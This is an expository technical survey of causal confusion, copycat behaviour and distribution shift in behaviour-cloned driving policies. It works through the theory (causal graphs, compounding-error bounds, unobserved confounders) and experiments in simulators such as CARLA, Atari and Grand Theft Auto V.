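# Causal confusion and generalisation failures of behaviour cloning in autonomous driving

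## Behaviour cloning, driving policies and causal confusion

Behaviour cloning trains a machine to act by supervised learning from recordings of an expert. In autonomous driving the expert is usually a human driver, though some researchers use a simulator's autopilot, which has information that no camera could supply. Training produces a driving policy, which is a function, nowadays a deep neural network, that turns camera images and a few other readings into steering and speed. The method is attractive because human-driven fleets can supply the recordings, nobody has to label pedestrians or lane markings by hand, and training happens off the road, so a partly trained policy cannot cause a collision.

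Behaviour cloning trains a policy on recorded driving, which shows what the driver did but not why. The policy can therefore learn to rely on cues that merely accompany the driver's actions. Such a policy can predict recorded driving very well and still fail when it drives the car itself. Researchers call this causal confusion and have tried different remedies. One is to give the policy an explicit model of which things in a scene cause which actions. Others are to improve the data, change the training, or let the policy practise.

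### The objective and one training pair

Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, set out a form of the problem that later studies of urban driving took over. The recording becomes a list of $N$ triples, each holding an observation $o_i$, a route command $c_i$ and the expert's action $a_i$. Training then searches for the parameters $\theta$ of the policy $\pi$ that make the summed loss as small as possible:

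$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi(o_i, c_i; \theta),\, a_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures the gap between the policy's action and the expert's.

The observation is a single image from a forward camera plus the car's current speed. A still image does not show the car's speed, and Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* that a policy without this input cannot learn when to accelerate or brake. The policy also receives a command, such as "turn right at the next intersection", because the same view of a junction can precede a left or a right turn. It outputs a steering angle and an acceleration, which is negative for braking.

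Current policies differ mainly in their details. KE:SAI, a research group that publishes its full training recipe, describes one in *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026). The policy plans a path instead of issuing pedal commands. Its inputs are the current front-camera image, the image from one second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, target points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the intended route. Papers often call speed, acceleration and similar readings "ego status".

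Take one training pair, with made-up numbers. The car is rolling towards a red light at 6 metres per second, the command is to follow the lane, and the expert's action is zero steering and an acceleration of −0.5 on the network's scale. The half-trained policy outputs steering of 0.1 and an acceleration of −0.1. The 2017 paper's loss adds the squared steering error to a weighted squared acceleration error:

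$$\ell = (s - s_{\text{expert}})^2 + \lambda\,(a - a_{\text{expert}})^2$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ this comes to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.09. Nearly all of it comes from braking too weakly, so the optimiser adjusts the network to brake harder on inputs like this one. But "inputs like this one" covers the red lamp, the queue of cars ahead, the falling speed and whatever else tends to be present when experts brake. The loss gives no reason to prefer the lamp. (In 2019 Codevilla and colleagues replaced the squared error with the absolute error, which tracks driving performance better. The indifference to causes remains.)

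### Distribution shift, and how to test a policy

Suppose the policy steers slightly too far to the right on a straight road. A few seconds later the car is half a metre off centre, and the camera shows the lane from a position that the human driver, who kept to the middle, almost never recorded. Because the policy had few such examples to learn from, its next error may well be larger, and the view after that even less like the training data. This difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets when it drives is called distribution shift.

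Ordinary supervised learning assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Driving violates this assumption because each action affects the next observation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed that errors can compound as a result, and that in the worst case their number grows with the square of the length of the drive.

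Engineers have long handled the steering version of this problem by adding examples of recovery to the training data. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) mounted extra cameras to the left and right of the central one and labelled each off-centre image with steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. Without such images, they wrote, the car slowly drifts off the road. Codevilla and colleagues (2017) found a similar camera arrangement insufficient and also disturbed the steering while a person was driving. They included only the driver's corrections in the training set, so it contained examples of getting back on course but none of veering off it.

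DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), by Ross and colleagues, is the more general method. The learner drives, and the expert labels the states the learner reached with the actions the expert would have taken there. The policy then trains again on all the data gathered so far, and the cycle repeats. Data from situations the learner reaches through its own driving are called on-policy data.

Distribution shift also explains why there are two ways to test a policy. Open-loop evaluation compares the policy's predictions with recorded driving, and the predictions don't change the recording. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy controls the car, on a road or in a simulator, and its actions affect what it observes next. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likens open-loop simulation to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but doesn't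 react to the car.

A policy's open-loop score and its actual driving performance can disagree in either direction. In *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, LeCun, Muller and colleagues trained a small robot truck whose steering, sorted into left, straight and right, differed from the human driver's on 35.8% of test frames. The truck still avoided obstacles well, because passing a tree on the left is as good as passing it on the right, and turning a moment later than the human did is usually harmless. Causal confusion produces the opposite and more dangerous mismatch, in which a policy that cannot drive gets a very good open-loop score.

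Most closed-loop research needs a simulator, usually the open-source CARLA (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, *CARLA*, 2017). It renders towns with traffic, pedestrians, weather and traffic lights, sends sensor readings to the policy, and receives steering, throttle and brake commands. A route planner supplies the turn instructions. The first release had two towns, one with 2.9 km of road for training and another with 1.4 km for testing, so that a policy could be tested on unfamiliar streets. The original tests let the car ignore traffic lights and speed limits, so they could not show whether a policy stopped at a red light or started again afterwards. The simulator has grown since, and *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes it as a standard platform for developing and benchmarking driving systems.

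### The brake-light example

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain the problem with an imagined pair of policies. Both have the same architecture and learn from the same drives. Policy A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has an indicator that lights up as soon as the driver brakes. Policy B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training loss, but on the road B drives well and A does not.

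In most recorded frames of braking, the driver was already pressing the pedal a moment earlier, so the indicator light is on. The rule "brake when the light is on" therefore fits the data almost perfectly, and it is far easier to learn from pixels than "brake when someone is about to step into the road". The rule fails once policy A drives. When a pedestrian steps out, the light is off because nobody has braked yet, so the policy does not brake and the light stays off.

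In this example, the pedestrian is a *cause* of the expert's braking. The indicator is a *nuisance variable*, which correlates with braking without causing it. The indicator and the braking are linked by a *confounder*, a common cause of both. Here the confounder is the situation a moment earlier, when the pedestrian was already in the road and the driver was already braking. That situation lit the indicator and made it very likely that the driver would still be braking now.

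An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. If a mechanic wired the indicator light to a separate switch and turned it on at random, the drivers would brake no more often than before. In symbols, P(brake | light on) is close to 1 in the recordings, while P(brake | do(light on)) is no higher than the ordinary rate of braking. A policy that learns the first quantity when the task requires the second suffers from causal confusion. De Haan and colleagues call this "causal misidentification", meaning that a cloned policy fails because it mistakes the causes of the expert's actions. In their account, the telltale symptom is that the policy drives worse when given more information.

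The mistake leads to failure only under distribution shift. If the expert kept control of the pedals, the light would still predict braking and nobody would notice the problem. Testing on held-out recordings does not expose it either, because they contain the same misleading correlation. Causal confusion also differs somewhat from plain drift, in which a car that is half a metre off centre produces an unfamiliar view. Policy A fails in front of an ordinary street and an unlit indicator, both of which it has met thousands of times, because the relation between the light and the right action has changed.

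Codevilla and colleagues argued in 2019 that demonstrations cannot separate true causes from spurious correlations unless researchers add an explicit causal model or on-policy demonstrations. This is hard to fault as a claim about what researchers can prove from recorded data, but whether a policy needs either addition to drive well is a separate, empirical question.

### Inertia and copycat

In real cars, a policy can be misled by a subtler cue than a brake indicator, such as the car's own speed. A car waiting at a red light produces many nearly identical training pairs with zero speed and no acceleration, but only a few in which the driver pulls away. The policy therefore associates low speed with not accelerating, so it stops too often and has trouble restarting. Codevilla and colleagues called this the *inertia problem*. The car may stop correctly at a red light but stay stopped after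 the light turns green.

The *copycat problem* is broader. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a policy that receives several recent frames, infers the expert's previous action from them, and repeats it. Suppose the expert brakes at a traffic light and then accelerates, over 400 frames in total. Copying the previous action is wrong in only one frame, at the critical switch from brake to throttle. When the policy itself drives, it copies its own previous action, so it keeps braking and never moves off. According to Wen and colleagues, the problem requires expert actions that correlate strongly over time and observations from which past actions are easy to recover.

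Papers use the terms "inertia" and "copycat" loosely, and KE:SAI treats them as one, the "inertia or copycat problem". Its example is a moving car that holds its speed and brakes too late when the vehicle ahead slows down, which does not involve restarting from a stop. Copycat behaviour is most usefully defined as any repetition of the previous action, in steering or speed, whether the policy recovers that action from past frames or from the speedometer. Inertia is then the special case in which a stopped or slow car stays that way. Both are forms of causal confusion, and Wen and colleagues consider copycat behaviour the most frequent form. Relying on the brake indicator is also copycat behaviour, because the indicator displays the driver's previous action.

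Speed is less clearly a nuisance variable than the dashboard indicator light, because drivers use it to decide how hard to brake. Masking the speedometer, unlike masking the light, therefore removes information the policy needs. Masking past frames does too, because they show how other vehicles are moving.

A shortcut is any cue, whether or not it involves the past, that lowers the training loss but is unreliable when the policy drives. Target points are a common shortcut. KE:SAI reports policies that steer towards the next point even when it lies off the road.

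### From ALVINN to 2026

The concern that a driving network might copy its inputs is almost as old as neural-network driving. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau described a network that steered a converted van in 1988 after training on 1,200 simulated road images. One input reported whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and Pomerleau gave that input random values early in training so that the network would not just copy it to the matching output. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau's van learned from a human driver in about five minutes, with shifted images added to provide examples of recovering from errors, which the human's driving lacked. Net-Scale Technologies' *Autonomous Off-Road Vehicle Control Using End-to-End Learning* (2004) explains why the builders of an off-road truck dropped a plan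 to use two consecutive frames as input. The frames would have revealed how the human was already turning, which is a good approximation of the output the network had to learn. LeCun and colleagues predicted in 2005 that such a robot "would simply turn in circles", but they gave only an argument and did not publish a comparison. End-to-end driving, in which one network covers the whole path from sensor to control, returned in 2016, when Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA collected about 72 hours of human driving and got a car to steer itself for about 98% of a typical trip, not counting lane changes and turns between roads. The term "causal confusion" followed in 2018 and 2019, first in an early version of the paper by de Haan and colleagues and then in the driving experiments of Codevilla and colleagues.

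"Most end-to-end autonomous-driving systems learn by imitating human driving logs", writes Wang in *DriveZero* (2026), although Wang's own system learns by practice in simulation, without human trajectories as training targets. The claim covers only end-to-end systems and does not show how many cars on the road were trained by imitation. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues write in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* that planners, the components that choose the car's path, have traditionally been either rule-based or trained by imitation. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, warns against relying on a pure end-to-end network and has a separate safety layer check every path its main system proposes. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), the company sees its competitors moving increasingly towards pure end-to-end networks.

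## Why low prediction error can still mean bad driving

### A stop at a traffic light

A stop at a red light illustrates the copycat problem. Suppose a camera records a 30-second stop at ten frames a second, giving 300 frames. The driver brakes in the first 290 and accelerates in the last ten, after the light turns green, so the action changes only once.

One policy copies the driver's previous action and is wrong on one of the 300 frames, an error of 0.33%. A second policy ignores the past and acts on the lamp, which it misreads on 2% of frames, so it makes about six mistakes. In an open-loop test, the copying policy therefore looks about six times better.

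Now let each policy drive. The copying policy starts with the brake on and never releases it, because the lamp plays no part in its rule. The lamp-reading policy takes red for green on about six of the 290 red frames. If those misreadings are scattered, each gives a tenth of a second of throttle, which moves the car a centimetre or two before it brakes again. On green, the chance that it fails to accelerate on both of the first two frames is 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500. The ride is jerky, but the car gets through the junction. (Real misreadings tend to cluster, for instance when low sun hits the camera, and a car that takes red for green for two seconds is dangerous. So 98% would not be good enough for a real car, but the open-loop test still ranks the two policies the wrong way round.)

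The ranking also depends on the frame rate, even though both policies would drive about the same at either rate. At 30 frames a second, the copying policy makes one error in 900 frames, so its error rate is even lower. At one frame a second, it makes one error in 30 frames, or 3.3%, and the lamp-reading policy has the lower error rate.

A network that combined the two rules, copying the previous action and also checking the lamp, would fit the recording best. But once a network has learned to copy, checking the lamp can correct only one frame in 300, so training does little to teach it to use the lamp.

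Wen and colleagues tested their two conditions for copycat behaviour, correlated actions and an input that reveals past ones, on six simulated robots whose policies received the two latest observations. For each robot, they trained a separate small network to predict the next action from the previous nine actions alone. On all six, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. The prediction error was about three times smaller for one robot and nearly forty times smaller for another. Clones that were more predictable relative to their experts tended to earn less of the expert's reward, and some clones of a running robot never started moving. Six tasks is a small sample, and the correlation does not prove that copying caused the poor results. But ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because in earlier studies that Wen and colleagues cite, adding past frames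 improved predictions on held-out demonstrations while making the policies perform worse.

The second condition is hard to remove by deleting an input. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone controller that copied its own last velocity command. When its developers withheld the command, the controller used the measured velocity instead, which carries nearly the same information. A driving model can likewise use the car's speedometer reading or past camera frames in place of its last command.

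### The causal graph of imitation

De Haan and colleagues explain such failures with a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. At time $t$, the policy receives a state $X^t$ with several components, such as the pedestrian, the road and the dashboard light, and the expert takes an action $A^t$. The previous state and action, together called $Z^t$, affect every component of $X^t$, so the graph has an arrow from $Z^t$ to each one. Only some components, the true causes, have an arrow to $A^t$, and the rest are nuisance variables.

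A nuisance variable correlates with the action anyway, through the common cause. For the dashboard light the path is:

$$\text{light} \leftarrow Z^t \rightarrow \text{pedestrian} \rightarrow A^t$$

While the expert drives, this path stays intact and a policy needs only $p(A \mid X)$, the probability of each action given what it observes. When the learner drives, its own actions enter $Z^t$ and help produce the next state. De Haan and colleagues model this change as an intervention on $X$, because something other than the expert's usual behaviour now sets the state. The policy then needs $p(A \mid do(X))$, which describes what the expert would do if someone placed the car in that state. The intervention deletes every arrow into $X$, which cuts the path through $Z^t$, so only the true causes still affect the action.

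They also prove that getting this second quantity, $p(A \mid do(X))$, right requires the right graph. They assume that the expert's and learner's graphs both have the form above, with the state already split into separate meaningful components, and that the learner's $p(A \mid do(X))$ equals the expert's for every state and every action. They also assume *faithfulness*, which means that variables are independent only where the graph implies it, never because two influences happen to cancel out. After the intervention, a component can be related to the action only through a direct arrow. Since the two distributions are equal, the same components are related to the action in both graphs, so the graphs have the same arrows and are identical.

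The last assumption is strong because it covers states that no car will ever reach, whereas a policy only has to act well in the states it does reach. A network could give the dashboard light a small weight, violating the theorem's conclusion, and still brake for every pedestrian. Under the theorem, the correct graph is necessary for perfect agreement in every state, but safe driving requires much less than that.

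### How errors compound

An older piece of theory explains the gap between prediction and driving without mentioning causes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the quadratic bound on compounding errors. As Ross and colleagues restate it, let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's action, measured on states the expert visits. Let $T$ be the number of steps and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then the policy's expected total cost $J(\pi)$ satisfies:

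$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Here $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's cost. $T$ is squared because the policy might make its first mistake at any of $T$ steps, and that mistake can put it in unfamiliar states for all the remaining steps, of which there are at most $T$.

For the copying policy at the traffic light, $T$ is 300 and $\epsilon$ is 1/300, so the bound $T^2\epsilon$ is 300, which allows failure at every step. An accuracy of 99.67% therefore guarantees nothing over a drive of 300 frames. The bound for the lamp-reading policy is 1,800, which is equally uninformative because it exceeds the number of steps. The theorem limits how badly a policy can perform but doesn't show which of two policies will drive better, and here it even gives the copying policy the lower bound.

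Errors do compound this badly in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor uses the previous output in a sequence as an input. That output is always correct in training, but at test time it is the predictor's own. With an error rate of 1/300 over 300 steps, their formula gives about 85 expected mistakes, compared with one if the predictor always received the correct previous output.

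Ross and colleagues show that if $\epsilon$ is measured on the states the learner itself visits, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. Here $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over straight afterwards. A false start gives the lamp-reading policy one bad frame, so $u$ is about 1 and the bound falls to 0.02 × 300, or 6. The copying policy does not benefit, because on its own drive it is wrong in every frame after the light turns green. This bound is the theoretical case for DAgger, in which the expert labels the learner's own states. The guarantee is weaker when the expert cannot undo a mistake, such as a collision, after which $u$ can be as large as $T$.

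### Covariate shift as a rival explanation

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that the failures de Haan and colleagues describe come from covariate shift, made worse by feedback from the policy's own earlier actions, and are not really causal. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a policy's inputs.

Spencer and colleagues object to De Haan and colleagues calling $Z^t$ a confounder, because it consists of the previous state and action, which are in the recordings. By the standard definition, a state $X$ and an action $A$ are confounded only if $p(A \mid do(X))$ differs from $p(A \mid X)$. Spencer and colleagues found no such difference in the set-ups they examined, because the learner could observe every variable.

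In the traffic light example, one frame of the recording combines a green light with a previous action of braking, and the driver accelerates in that frame. Over many recordings, the probability of accelerating given "green light, was braking" is therefore close to 1, and an experiment that put drivers in that situation would find the same. A flexible enough network would learn the right action from enough such frames. On this account, a policy fails because its data are limited or because it cannot represent what the expert does. The remaining error is concentrated in the few frames that matter, and feedback then amplifies it.

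Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems into three regimes. In the table, $C$ is the largest ratio, over all states, of the learner's visit frequency to the expert's.

| Regime | Can the policy represent the expert's behaviour? | Did the expert visit the states the learner reaches? | Worst-case extra cost of cloning | What is enough to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not needed | None, given enough data | More recordings |
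| Goldilocks | No | Yes, so $C$ is finite | The smaller of $TCu\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$ | Recordings and a simulator |
| Hard | No | Not all of them | $T^2\epsilon$ | Expert labels on the learner's own states |

They suspect that many real problems belong in the middle row. Their remedy is to run the learner in a simulator, find the states it reaches more often than the expert does, and give the matching expert frames more weight in training. A car stuck at a green light spends nearly all its time in a state that makes up one frame in 300 of the recording. That frame could be given a few hundred times the weight, and copying would then no longer produce a low training error.

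Spencer and colleagues are right on the narrow point, since the learner observes everything in de Haan's graph. But the two accounts are closer than the dispute suggests, because de Haan and colleagues also present causal confusion as an effect of distribution shift. When two rules differ on only one frame in 300, it still makes sense to ask which one the network has learned.

The two accounts lead to different expectations. If every relevant variable is visible, Spencer's account predicts that better coverage and a more capable network will shrink the problem without identifying any nuisance variable. De Haan's account predicts that the surest gain comes from finding the misleading input and ignoring it. Spencer and colleagues would expect that to make control worse in some ways, because a controller often needs its past actions to behave smoothly.

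The accounts should also lead to different predictions when the car itself changes. Suppose engineers reweight the data until a policy drives well with a working dashboard light, and then the bulb fails. Reweighting corrected the policy only for the states it reached with the bulb working, so the policy may still depend on the light. The failure would not affect a policy that uses only true causes.

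Spencer and colleagues found that, with 25 expert demonstrations, plain cloning came close to the expert on most of seven standard control tasks. On a hopping robot task, for example, it scored 3,258 against the expert's 3,554. They also repeated experiments in which de Haan and colleagues had reported weak cloning, and got reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different networks. These findings count against reading every failed clone as a failure of causal reasoning. They are weak evidence about cars, though, because Spencer and colleagues themselves consider these benchmarks too easy to reproduce the compounding errors of real driving. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about robots generally, and advises looking at data coverage, the length of the history, training choices and distribution shift before blaming supervised learning.

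### Causes the learner cannot see

Spencer and colleagues concede that a clone can perform badly even with unlimited data in one case, when the expert acted on something missing from the learner's input. This differs from the dashboard light example, where the policy had an extra input that it would have been better off without.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a policy that learns from drone footage of a motorway when to accelerate. It uses the positions and speeds of a car and the car in front, but the human driver also watched the front car's tail light, which the drone cannot see. In their toy version, every variable is 0 or 1, and the traffic situation and the tail light are independent coin tosses. The driver chooses action 1 when the two match and 0 when they differ, which always earns the full reward of 1. Without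 the tail light, the driver's recorded actions look like coin tosses unrelated to the traffic. A perfect clone therefore acts at random and earns 0.5 on average.

Further training can't help, because the clone already matches the recorded behaviour exactly. The example is deliberately extreme; real traffic usually gives some hint of what the car in front is doing.

Zhang and colleagues also work out when imitation is possible. Plain behaviour cloning achieves the expert's performance, and so is formally justified, if the learner sees everything that directly influenced the expert's action and no hidden factor affects both that action and something else in the system. If the learner sees less, cloning can still work when some set of visible inputs $W$ passes a test. The test removes the arrows that leave the action from the causal graph, so that the action no longer affects anything, and checks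 whether the action and the outcome are now independent given $W$. If they are, $W$ accounts for every other link between them, and a clone trained on $W$ alone will match the expert. If no set passes, the graph cannot guarantee success, although the particular numbers in a dataset sometimes still allow it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that without a suitable set of inputs, for any cloned policy one can construct a world that fits the graph and in which the clone falls short of the expert.

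The tail light fails the test because it influences both the driver's action and whether that action was a good one, and nothing in the drone's view can substitute for it. Often, though, a policy can observe something that substitutes for what it is missing. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a driver who reacts to car horns and a policy with no microphone. The positions of the cars ahead, behind and alongside determine whether a horn sounds, so a policy with cameras on all sides can work out what the driver heard and imitate perfectly. Without the side cameras, no policy can score above 0.5, while the driver scores 1. The paper also shows that on a longer drive, it is not enough to apply the standard test to each decision in turn, because by the second decision the learner's own first action has replaced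 the expert's and no longer reflects what the expert knew. The paper's criterion therefore works backwards from the last action.

Hidden causes can also produce behaviour that looks just like copycat driving. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives the example of two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model trained on these demonstrations, but never told where the prize is, picks a box at random. It then treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as it would the expert's. Because the expert always chooses correctly, the model predicts success with certainty when the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a *delusion*. The solution is to treat the model's own past actions as interventions, $do(a)$, which carry no information about where the prize is.

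A driving policy could make the same mistake. Suppose the recorded drivers brake when they hear a siren, which the policy cannot hear. If the policy brakes by chance, it may treat its own braking as evidence of a siren and keep braking, because braking in the recordings usually meant there was one. Ortega and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a model that has to find the best of five options over twenty rounds. When the model treated its own choices as evidence, it tended to repeat them. It settled on a wrong option in two of the three runs they show, choosing the same one nineteen times in one of those runs. When it treated its choices as interventions, it moved towards the best option in all three.

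A car that keeps braking may have learned to copy an action that appears in its input, or it may be making false inferences about something its input doesn't show. Better coverage can fix the first problem. Ortega and colleagues write that the second remains however capable the model is and however much data it has, unless an expert labels the learner's own drives or someone adds assumptions about the hidden cause. They expect the effect to be negligible where observations are rich enough to reveal what the expert knew, which is a reason to add sensors.

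History is difficult to handle because the past frames that help a policy infer why the driver braked also reveal that the driver was braking. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes factors that only the expert could see from disturbances that neither expert nor learner could see. Its method gives the policy access to history so that it can infer what the expert saw. But *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that an earlier measurement can contain information about hidden context and so create associations that are not causal.

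### What recorded driving can identify

*Causal discovery* algorithms try to find the true causes in the recordings. A common approach tests which variables become independent once others are known, and keeps the causal graphs that fit the results. Zeng, Cai and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* that such methods usually recover a family of graphs that imply the same independences. Many also assume faithfulness and that there are no hidden common causes. Stronger assumptions, for example about the form of the noise, can single out one graph.

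Identifying causes looks easy in imitation learning, because the time order determines the direction of the causal arrows. The remaining task is to find which components of the state have an arrow to the action. In de Haan's graph, a component is a cause if it still carries information about the action once $Z^t$, the previous state and action, is known.

De Haan and colleagues tried the test on MountainCar, a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, with the previous action added to the inputs as a nuisance variable. They measured how many bits of information each input carries about the expert's action. The two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits and the nuisance variable 0.654, so correlation alone could not distinguish the true causes from the nuisance variable. Once $Z^t$ was known, the figures fell to 0.013 and 0.019 for the true causes and 0.027, the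 highest of the three, for the nuisance variable. A discovery algorithm would classify none of them as a cause.

The test fails because the simulator is deterministic. The previous state and action fully determine the current state, so the current state adds no information even when the expert is responding to it, which violates faithfulness. Real roads are less predictable, but most of the scene can still be predicted a tenth of a second after the last frame, and fixed parts such as the car's own bonnet never change. De Haan and colleagues conclude that finding the causes requires intervention, either by asking an expert about chosen states or by running candidate policies.

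Recordings still show what drivers do in common situations. If they include every cause and every relevant combination of circumstances, they also show what a driver would do under intervention, but they cannot reveal the response to a combination that never occurred. Shao (2025) points out in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* that when causes are hidden, what a learner can recover depends heavily on structural assumptions about the environment and the data. One popular assumption is that the data contain an *instrumental variable*, which affects the action but influences the outcome only through that action. The data alone usually cannot confirm this assumption.

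This is why more of the same data may not help. A thousand recordings like the one at the traffic light hold 300,000 frames and 1,000 changes of action, and copying is still right on 99.67% of the frames. The extra examples can help a network that is able to learn both rules, but they do not reduce copying's advantage in prediction error. Engineers can remove that advantage by keeping only the last second before each driver pulls away and the first second after, which shrinks each recording to 20 frames with one change of action. The copying policy's error then rises to 5%, and the lamp-reading policy, at 2%, now predicts better as well as driving better. Selecting different frames would not fix the policy trained on drone footage, which needs a camera that can see the tail light.

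## Experiments that plant a misleading cue

### One extra input

In the traffic light example, copying the previous action gives a low training error. To test whether trained networks learn to copy, de Haan and colleagues gave a network the previous action as an extra input and kept everything else the same.

The experiments used five simulated tasks: MountainCar, Hopper and three Atari games. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling over. The Atari games were Pong, a simple form of table tennis, and the driving games Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs that had learned each task by trial and error.

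Each task had two versions. In the "confounded" version, the policy also received the expert's previous action, unlabelled, as an extra number in its input or, in the Atari games, as a small white digit in the corner of the screen. In the "original" version, random noise replaced the extra number to keep the input the same length, and the Atari screens had no digit. Both versions used the same network architecture and demonstrations, so the cue was the only systematic difference. Once the trained policy was in control, the cue showed its own previous action instead of the expert's.

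The policies with the extra information did worse on all five tasks. In Pong, the policy that could see the digit had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations but earned less reward when it played, so choosing between the two policies by validation loss would have picked the worse one.

Without the cue, the policy's rewards approached the expert's as the training set grew. With the cue, the policy needed many more demonstrations to reach the same level in some cases and never reached it in others. The cases where more demonstrations eventually worked fit the view of Spencer and colleagues that the problem is a lack of coverage. The other cases fit it less well, although an even larger training set might have been enough.

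Later studies repeated the Atari experiment on more games. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) used demonstrations from human players instead of trained programs, and trained eight policies for each version of each game. Plain cloning scored lower with the cue in all 15 games. The median loss was about a quarter of the score, but the cue's effect varied widely by game, from a 1% loss in Freeway to 64% in DemonAttack.

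The "original" versions also contain misleading cues. Park, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found that a policy trained on ordinary Pong images relied on the on-screen score and played badly when they covered it. A policy trained with the score covered played well whether or not the score was visible.

### A planted cue in a driving simulator

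Enduro and UpNDown are only loosely driving games. *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) planted a similar cue in CARLA. It added icons along the top of each camera image: a red circle that imitated a brake light, and arrows that showed the steering direction and, by their thickness, how much throttle the car had used a moment earlier. The icons did not change the car's behaviour or the expert's recorded actions.

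The recordings came from Banayeeanzade and colleagues, who had people drive ten routes twenty times each. Gong and colleagues trained one policy by plain cloning and another with an added penalty for responding to parts of the image that a vision-language model marks as irrelevant. They tested each policy with 20 drives on the training routes and 20 on new ones. The driving score, out of 100, combines progress, safety and efficiency.

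| Policy | Icons in the image? | Score on training routes | Score on new routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | No | 47.83 | 12.20 |
| Plain cloning | Yes | 32.77 | 8.83 |
| Cloning with the attention penalty | No | 62.36 | 30.17 |
| Cloning with the attention penalty | Yes | 44.73 | 26.76 |

On the training routes, the icons lowered plain cloning's score by 15 points, or nearly a third. On new routes the score fell by only 3.4 points. That drop could be chance with so few drives, and the policy already drove so badly there that its score had little room to fall. The penalty improved driving in every condition, but the icons still lowered the score of the policy trained with it by 17.6 points on the training routes, slightly more than for plain cloning.

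This experiment is the closest driving counterpart to de Haan's dashboard light, and it confirms that the mechanism works on street scenes. The size of the effect is harder to generalise, because Banayeeanzade and colleagues chose the ten routes for their high potential for causal confusion and the recordings total only 71 minutes. A policy trained on thousands of hours might or might not depend less on the icons; the Atari results were mixed.

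Another design would measure reliance on the cue more directly. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes a test on simulated robot manipulation in which each task has its own camera viewpoint during training. At test time, the experimenters swap the viewpoints and check whether the robot does the task it was instructed to do or the one previously paired with that viewpoint. The equivalent in CARLA would be to light the brake icon at random while the policy drives, which would distinguish reliance on the icon from generally poor driving.

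Experiments with a planted cue show that networks will take a shortcut when one is available, but not how often ordinary driving data contain a shortcut this easy. The Atari digit gives the previous action exactly, in the same place in every frame, whereas a network in a real car would have to infer it from speed or from how the scene has moved. Wen and colleagues made this point about de Haan's experiments, all of which add the previous action explicitly. Their own clones copied the previous action without a planted cue, but those clones also controlled simulated robots.

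### Driving history in Grand Theft Auto V

De Haan and colleagues took their evidence from driving without a planted cue from an earlier paper by another group, *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). Wang and colleagues tested whether a policy drives better if it receives an overhead sketch of nearby cars and pedestrians along with the camera image. They trained it in the video game Grand Theft Auto V on 2.5 million frames, with the game's own navigation system as the expert. They also tested versions of the sketch that added either the car's recent path or a rough road map.

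The policies were tested on ten drives at each of eight new locations, and each drive lasted about ten minutes of game time. If the car got stuck for 30 seconds, the game's autopilot took over briefly, which counted as an intervention.

| Added to the sketch | Loss on held-out driving | Average distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
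| Nothing | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| The car's recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| A road map | 1.010 | 218.94 | 2.99 ± 4.49 | 4.12 ± 4.42 |

(Wang and colleagues call the loss "perplexity", but it is the average negative log-likelihood of the expert's action, so it can fall below 1. If they used natural logarithms, the policy with history gave the expert's action a typical probability of 43%, against 37% for the policy without it.)

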